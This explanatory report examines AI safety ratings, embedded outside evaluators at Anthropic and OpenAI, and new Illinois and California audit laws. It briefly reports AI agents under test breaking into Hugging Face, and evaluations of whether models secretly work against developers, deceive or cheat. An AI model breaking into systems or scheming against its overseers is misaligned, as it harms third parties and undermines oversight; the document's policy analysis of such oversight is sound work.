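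Agreement between the ratings is weaker confirmation than it seems. For the safety frameworks domain, the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, though its own reviewers decide the grades. It also uses AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. If SaferAI missed a weakness in a framework, the institute's reviewers could easily miss it too. Investors can eventually compare rival bond ratings with defaults, but AI safety has no test as clear, because a careless developer may go years without a disaster and a careful one may have one through bad luck.

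### Have the companies responded?

Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that more than half of them now answer it, after little or no interest at first. He was assessing his own organisation's work. Participation has not grown lately. Five of eight companies answered in the winter and five of nine in the summer, when Meta started answering and xAI stopped.

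Meta's progress fits his claim best. The winter edition's recommendations to Meta were to complete the survey, share more about its risk assessments and sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. By the summer Meta had completed the survey, disclosed more internal and outside testing and published a fuller safety framework, though it still declined to sign the code. It was the only company whose overall score rose. The index may have contributed to these changes, but the reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude had changed after a leadership reshuffle, and new American and European rules were pushing several companies to publish more.

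Whistleblowing policies changed in the same direction. Anthropic promised in the winter to release its policy soon, and had done so by the summer. The institute had drawn attention to the subject by including 16 questions about it in its survey. But DeepSeek received similar advice to publish a whistleblowing policy and a safety framework, and the institute found neither for the summer edition.

So far, companies have mostly made inexpensive changes. The Future of Life Institute presents its advice to each company as ways to raise the company's score "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a policy or answering 35 questions costs little. In both editions, reviewers told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to set measurable thresholds for stronger safeguards, and in the summer they also advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their weakened pledges to pause. Those changes could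 delay a model worth billions of dollars, and a slightly better grade is unlikely to make up for the delay.

Even a large effect of the index would be hard to measure. Economists could measure the effect of the Gujarat reforms because 240 plants continued under the old rules. The institute grades nearly all the leading developers, which leaves no comparable group of ungraded companies, and the same laws, scandals and rivals affect all the developers. A better test would look at what each company does after receiving specific advice, checking its conduct as well as the next document describing it.

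## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access approaching an employee's. They can see much more than the reviewers behind the AI Safety Index, who worked mostly from public documents. An embedded evaluator might watch a model being trained, read unreleased test results and ask the engineers why they ignored a warning. But evaluators need the company's consent to enter, so the company can bargain over who comes, what they see and what they may publish.

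### From a break-in to a pledge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI gave the researchers two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

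On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly, with embedded evaluators as a first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

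### What the researchers asked for

Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, one of the AI Safety Index's reviewers. They wanted every frontier AI developer to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

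| Condition | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Independence | The evaluator has full editorial control. The developer does not own or govern it, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. |
| Range | The developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disclose where they disagree. |
| Openness | Evaluators publish their findings, methods and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The developer gets a limited time to redact, and only to protect critical interests such as trade secrets, privacy and security. |
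| Protection | Evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions are safe from retaliatory lawsuits and keep their funding. |
| Access | Evaluators see what senior staff doing similar risk assessments see, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data, and can talk to staff one to one. |

The independence condition does not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, and a fixed fee would satisfy it. Under the letter, the developer can also choose its evaluator, which Gujarat's present rules do not allow firms to do.

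The signatories included staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which evaluate Anthropic or OpenAI, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. These staff know from experience what hinders evaluations, but they would also benefit if developers had to offer evaluators better terms.

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the day the letter appeared. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work. It will test models and their safeguards, and deliberately try to make the models misbehave ("red-teaming").

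Anthropic pays for this work directly. Anthropic and Accenture also expect to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years. Anthropic says the money is for building evaluation capacity, while Accenture describes it more broadly in its press release as investment in AI safety. The figure is a spending forecast, not a fee, so it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

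Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, which Anthropic (2025) said would form one of the largest groups of Claude practitioners in the world. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

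If the furniture factory's auditor also ran shops selling the factory's chairs, it could lose chair sales as well as next year's audit by writing a bad report. Suppose Accenture earned $20 million a year from evaluating Claude and $400 million from helping businesses install it. Its F, the business it would risk by refusing a pass, would be $420 million. Paying the evaluation fee from a public fund would remove only $20 million of that. The letter's ban on "other significant commercial business" addresses the remaining $400 million, and Accenture plainly does not meet that condition.

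Accenture has strengths that a small non-profit lacks. It has about 799,000 staff and $70 billion in annual revenue, so losing any one client would not ruin it, and it sees how ordinary businesses use AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. But losing the Anthropic account would still hurt the executives who manage it far more than it would hurt Accenture as a whole.

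Anthropic said it would fund Accenture itself because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It had already proposed this in June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Rated firms rarely say that they should not be paying their raters. The admission makes the conflict of interest easier for outsiders to judge but does not reduce it.

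### METR's terms at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a very different arrangement with METR, in which METR uses its own funding. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

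Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this material to outsiders, who can report their conclusions. The value of these reports depends on whether Anthropic can block conclusions it dislikes.

Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require only narrowly defined kinds of redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, it could say that readers need a missing figure to judge the report's main conclusion.

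Only the highest of Anthropic's three planned tiers combines these publication rights with employee-like access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

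SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In October, Accenture, which Anthropic paid, was still at an early stage of its work and had less access and weaker publication rights than METR, which Anthropic did not pay.

METR had to negotiate for its terms. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposals, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. An evaluator that needed the fee might have found it harder to hold out for such terms.

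Anthropic's leaders compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the bank, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR's evaluators likewise have desks and computers at Anthropic, but they are there by invitation. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank can't make the examiner leave.

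### Four agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI had published principles for outside assessors in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one was that the company should get time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It is harder to justify if the finding is that managers overruled a safety team, because the delay then mainly lets the company announce a reform before the finding is published.

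OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It names four organisations with different jobs and different terms:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Payment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | No fee reported | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to |
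| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | No fee reported | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR takes no fee | OpenAI agreed to less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

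(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer's software rewards good results.)

Neither ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* nor Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports whether Apollo or Goodfire charges for the work. OpenAI has told the Future of Life Institute that it offers to pay all its outside testers, so both may be paid.

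Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 500 person-days, compared with at most 18 person-days in total for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

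Apollo's use of interviews is more restricted. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from a gap in the test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, since the engineer may not know that another team ran the test. But interviews are most useful when the records are missing or misleading, and that is when Apollo would find it hardest to establish a claim without OpenAI's help.

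OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can talk to freely. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That may deter an engineer who wants to complain about her manager. Clothing factories coached their workers before audits, but a company with an approved list might not need to if it listed only people it trusted to be tactful. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

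Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap, because messages written before an evaluator arrived are hard to tailor to the evaluation.

Transluce has published its own terms in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI studying a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI may refuse Transluce's requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

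OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category could cover a great deal, because evaluators go inside a company to learn things that aren't public. But Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could mislead readers even if every published sentence is true. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch nine out of ten deceptive answers from a released model but only four out of ten from a newer, internal-only one. The public report could include the first result but not the second. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation would get the complete version. That offers some protection, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment.

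Goodfire looks more like a consultant than an auditor. It will help OpenAI's researchers find and fix faults during training and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this seems much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but its owners have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because they might sell to it later.

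METR has more freedom than Goodfire, but only within one very large OpenAI training run. It can set its own priorities there, and study saved versions of the model and records of what the model did. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it signed in September. The programme falls short of what Altman had promised earlier that month. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen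 these relationships. Starting with limited access is reasonable when outsiders will see trade secrets, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Until then, METR's position at Anthropic is much closer to "employee-like" than any outside evaluator's at OpenAI.

### How the arrangements measure up

Both companies have gone some way towards the letter's condition on range, since Anthropic works with three evaluators and OpenAI with four. On the other conditions the arrangements compare roughly as follows:

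| Arrangement | Independence | Openness | Protection | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | No | Not yet | No | Not yet |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Anthropic and METR | Yes, but disputed | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Partly | Partly | Unclear | No |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Doubtful | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and METR | Yes, but disputed | Partly | Partly | No |
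| OpenAI and Transluce | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |

SecureBio fails on independence because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish and so lacks full editorial control. The letter makes exceptions only for the sensitive data of customers and other outsiders, but Anthropic also withholds model architecture and privileged documents, so METR's access there falls slightly short. "Partly" under protection means the evaluator has no fee to lose but may still have no guarantee against being sued or losing access.

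An arrangement could meet all five conditions and still achieve little, because none of them requires a developer to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. Loblaw, for example, did nothing about its auditors' report on New Wave.

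### How access can work like a fee

Evaluators who take no money from a company still want it to give them access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind the state's new legislation on AI auditors, said evaluators had been telling her they have to be careful because they want companies "to let us back in". She wondered what they were avoiding saying, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This is second-hand evidence from unnamed people, and it doesn't establish that anyone has softened a particular report. But the evaluators had little to gain by admitting this pressure to a legislator.

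Suppose donors give an evaluator $10 million a year because it has access to five AI developers. If one developer ends that access and the donors cut their support in proportion, the evaluator loses $2 million a year. Its F is therefore $2 million, even though no developer has ever paid it.

Control over access may give a developer more leverage over an evaluator than payment does, in one respect. An auditor that loses a furniture factory as a client can look for another client to replace the fee, but only Anthropic can let someone inspect Claude's training. Pooled funding would not solve this, because the developer could still refuse access to an evaluator whose salaries the pool paid.

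Access also affects p, the chance of exposure, because outsiders cannot backcheck an embedded evaluator's work as they could a pollution auditor's. If an embedded evaluator leaves out a damaging document, only the developer's staff and any other evaluators who have seen it are likely to notice. Having several evaluators, as the letter requests, helps only if their work overlaps. OpenAI has given its four evaluators largely separate tasks, so Apollo may never see the evidence behind Transluce's report.

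Developers can also use access as a reward. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. Transluce will write its first report while the details of its larger 2027 assessment are still undecided. Even without a threat from either company, an evaluator can see that a diplomatic report might help. The companies have a legitimate reason to proceed in stages, because they need to see whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company gave an evaluator a larger role because it kept secrets or because it wrote a gentle report.

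The evaluator has some leverage too. Anthropic has promised independent scrutiny, so it would look bad if METR left and explained why. An evaluator has the most leverage when it is well known and has its own money. A small, little-known organisation can leave without causing a scandal, and OpenAI, with four evaluators, could lose one and still have a programme.

The letter's protection condition doesn't fully deal with this problem. It mentions lawsuits and loss of funding as forms of retaliation, but doesn't explicitly protect an evaluator whose developer declines to renew the arrangement.

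### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic, so its independence matters a great deal. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned that independence because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Tom's Hardware reports that METR's money comes from individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

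METR's reply answers only part of the criticism, because a ban on money from companies and their executives would still allow gifts from other Anthropic shareholders. Suppose a donor gives METR $5 million a year and owns $200 million of Anthropic shares. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the donor $10 million, twice the annual gift. METR might never think about this, and the donor might want harsh reports anyway. But to judge the risk, an outsider would need to know how much METR depends on donors with large stakes in Anthropic.

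ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that AI companies have also given METR access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It could hardly test a model without using it, and an evaluator that had to buy every token might test less. But free tokens for general engineering work also save METR money.

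Social ties are harder to deal with. Few people know how to investigate an AI model for hidden faults, and many of them will have friends or former colleagues at the companies. An evaluator could avoid this by hiring from outside the field, but those hires might not understand what they were looking at. The letter calls for both independence and "deep relevant technical expertise", which are hard to find together in such a small field. Accountants have a similar problem when former colleagues go to work for clients, but they have many more people to choose from.

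METR may depend less on Anthropic because it has evaluated models from OpenAI and other developers for years, and could continue if Anthropic shut it out. However, its publications about Anthropic are better evidence of how independent it is than its donor list, and it released a substantial one in November.

### What METR reported in November

On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based this on about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and on interviews with employees. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself was speeding up the research. It found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress within the next 12 months, but said it might have missed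 one and that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks.

Anthropic had reasons to dislike the report. It appeared less than two months after Amodei had urged the industry to slow down, and in the month Anthropic planned to go public. METR had also read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". A captured evaluator would tend to avoid telling the public that a company's official safety report gave too mild a picture.

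The report is an imperfect test, because Anthropic may have welcomed some of its content. Investors considering Anthropic's shares might be pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A finding that a model had deceived its developers, or that managers had hidden an incident, would be a tougher test than one about speed.

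The report also did not test the October agreement. McCandlish said the work began before the embedding programme and was separate from it. The report does show that METR will criticise Anthropic while it has people working in Anthropic's offices.

The redactions are more troubling than the findings. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said it could not share its more detailed estimates and that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Like someone looking at an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, readers must largely trust the assessor, although METR has told them how much evidence is missing.

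McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This argument is serious, because if a technique has doubled the speed of AI research, publishing it could help every rival do the same. The letter also allows redactions to protect intellectual property and public safety. But Anthropic is the company being evaluated, and it would profit from keeping the technique secret even if publishing it were safe, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or commercial interest led to the redactions.

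To check METR's work without publishing any secrets, a second evaluator could read the full 100 pages and report only whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has similarly suggested that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their quality. Someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the second evaluator, or the second review would have the same weakness as the first.

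McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress, which readers could compare with METR's. Transluce planned to begin its six weeks at OpenAI in early December and finish in January 2027. Its promised list of refused requests should be useful, but a short list could mean either that OpenAI granted access freely or that Transluce limited what it asked for.

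## Laws and proposals for compulsory AI audits

METR can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it. A law could take that decision away from the developer. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly audits of the largest AI developers. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, but neither requires a developer to hire one. In both states, the developer may still choose and pay its auditor.

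### Illinois orders a yearly audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that California and New York have no such requirement.

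The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can forbid copying or note-taking.

The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

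The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it on the same grounds. Officials therefore have no automatic right to check whether a claimed "trade secret" is really an embarrassing finding. METR can question Anthropic's redactions in public, but an Illinois auditor might not be able to, because the developer may impose confidentiality requirements.

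A bigger weakness is that the developer writes most of the rules it is audited against. The Act requires the developer's framework to describe how it sets danger thresholds, but the Act does not set any itself. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 50%. Instead of adding the safeguards, the developer could raise the threshold to 60%, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and pass its next audit. This is a realistic worry, because by 2026 four leading developers had already weakened their pledges to pause. The Act does at least make the developer explain the change publicly, and it forbids materially false statements about compliance.

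The penalties are also small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Act calls for a profession that does not exist. It requires audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards" by people who understand the safety of frontier models. Accountants have such standards, but most lack the safety expertise. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo have that expertise but no settled standards. The Act also doesn't specify how deep the audit must go, so an auditor could probably satisfy it with work at one of the lower of Brundage and colleagues'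 four AI Assurance Levels, relying heavily on what the developer supplies.

### California regulates the auditors

California began by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that create two tiers of AI auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, 2026). In the lower tier, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state from 2029. These audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The upper tier is voluntary and consists of independent verification organizations (IVOs), which the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI.

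AB 1405, which creates the register, has the more detailed conflict rules. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the text of the law, auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence;
- evaluate systems or controls they designed or ran themselves;
- assign anyone who had a significant role in the matter under audit as the company's employee during the previous 12 months;
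- let the people doing an audit seek or accept a job with the audited company while they work on it.

Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic could well disqualify Accenture from doing a covered audit. But tests of a model's abilities may not be covered audits, since the definition concerns compliance with state law.

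An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Developers can pay evaluators well, so the prospect of a job could influence an auditor as much as the prospect of another contract.

The law also requires auditors to report what they couldn't check, including gaps in their access, but they give this report to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Outsiders can look up an auditor's qualifications on the register, but not its findings. The law offers some protection against auditors wrongly passing companies by letting anyone report an auditor's misconduct to the state and forbidding auditors to punish employees who do so.

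Under California's SB 813, an applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) must show its competence and propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods it will use, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must send the state a report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it need not report what it found at particular developers.

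CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that AB 1405's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework". But SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), and its author's office calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

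Earlier drafts of the California law gave developers a strong reason to take part. In one, a company could have used its model's certificate as a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is only evidence that a court may consider. Legislators also dropped a plan, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, for a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI.

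Neither state explicitly limits how much of an auditor's revenue may come from one developer. An evaluator that earns $4 million of its $5 million revenue from OpenAI could depend on that contract even if it owned no OpenAI shares and charged a fixed fee. A 15% limit would prevent this, but the evaluator would then need at least seven clients, and the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. A large firm such as Accenture could easily meet the limit and still have other business with the developer to protect. A revenue limit therefore needs a separate rule on other business, and even then it might exclude many of the small specialists who know the most.

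### The November recommendations

Newsom soon moved to build on his new laws. On 18 September he ordered the state to publish its criteria for IVOs by May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline, and asked experts whether frontier developers should have to accept auditors on site, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

In a report published on 18 November, the experts recommended that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also wanted the state to be able to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The standards and testing would fix two problems with the Illinois Act, because companies could no longer write all their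 own standards and auditors would examine the models as well as the paperwork.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports two recommendations on auditors' independence. California would license auditors and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having state officials assign evaluations instead of letting developers choose their evaluators. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

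The experts also propose a surcharge on audit fees, so they apparently expect developers to keep paying for audits. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project. The surcharge could slightly discourage thorough audits. At 10%, for example, it would add $50,000 to a $500,000 audit and $300,000 to a $3 million one. A flat levy on developers would raise the same money without widening the price gap between basic and thorough audits.

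| Measure | Who must undergo an audit | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Summary and redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | No one, but auditors must register from 2029 | Not specified | Audited company may pay | Details of the auditor |
| California SB 813 | No one | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer may pay | Criteria for becoming an IVO |
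| California experts' proposal | AI companies | Possibly the state | Developer, with a surcharge | Not yet settled |

None of the experts' proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills starting 7 December, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised quick action only on incident reporting and shutdown powers, not on audits.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Republican Representative Jay Obernolte supports it and that the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own Act only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as its own, so a federal testing requirement alone would not be enough.

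A company that ignores the voluntary White House Accord risks embarrassment but no penalty.

### Audits of online platforms and hiring tools

Some companies already have to undergo similar audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois duty to the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 37 of that law requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly audit, which ends in an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive with comments" could mean one small fault or several serious ones, so readers have to check the report to find out which. As in Illinois, the audited company hires the auditor.

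New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a bad ratio and keep using the tool. The law applies only to tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and the employer is usually the first to judge whether its tool does. If an employer publishes no audit, an applicant can't tell whether it has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers.

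Illinois should find it easier than New York to identify which companies must be audited. Few companies are large enough for the duty to apply, and from 2027 those companies must file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. But like New York, Illinois requires a developer to publish faults in its risk management without always requiring it to make its models safer.

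### The case for competing verifiers

California's independent verification organizations (IVOs) come from a more ambitious plan. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, as the bill's source. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants to separate the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how to measure it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023.

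In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl summarises a plan in which the government first sets standards for outcomes, then licenses several private independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check whether developers meet them. Developers that opt in must get a certificate from an IVO, and the certificate partly protects them from liability. An IVO that fails to make its clients meet the standards can lose its licence.

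Competition among independent verification organizations (IVOs) is supposed to improve how models are tested. Suppose the government requires that a model refuse 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. One IVO tests this with 1,000 typed questions, and another invents software that tries a million rephrasings at half the price. Developers would switch to the better and cheaper test without waiting for a legislature to rewrite the rules.

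But a third IVO could ask 100 easy questions and charge even less. Scholl expects developers to choose it because they want a certificate quickly and cheaply. He adds that the market may not correct this. Building buyers want strict fire checks because they could lose the building. Some AI buyers, however, might treat minimal oversight as a selling point, since many of the people a model could harm are not its customers.

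The threat of losing a licence deters lax work only if the government can detect it fairly soon. Suppose lax checks bring an IVO an extra $3 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. If the government catches the IVO after two years, the IVO ends up $14 million worse off than an honest one. If the government takes ten years, the IVO ends up $10 million better off. Scholl makes this point about credit rating agencies, which faced penalties long after they had collected their fees.

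Catastrophes are too rare to reveal careless developers quickly. If a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 3% chance, the careless one still has an 86% chance of going five years without one. The government would need to check something it can observe more often, such as how frequently a model gives dangerous answers to independent testers. A second team could repeat those tests, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The plan is therefore more convincing for risks that testers can measure repeatedly than for risks such as a future model escaping its developer's control.

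According to Scholl, the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's version of the plan could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Fathom's IVOs have no such option, so they could punish a developer only by giving up its fees.

### How far the rating agencies are a fair comparison

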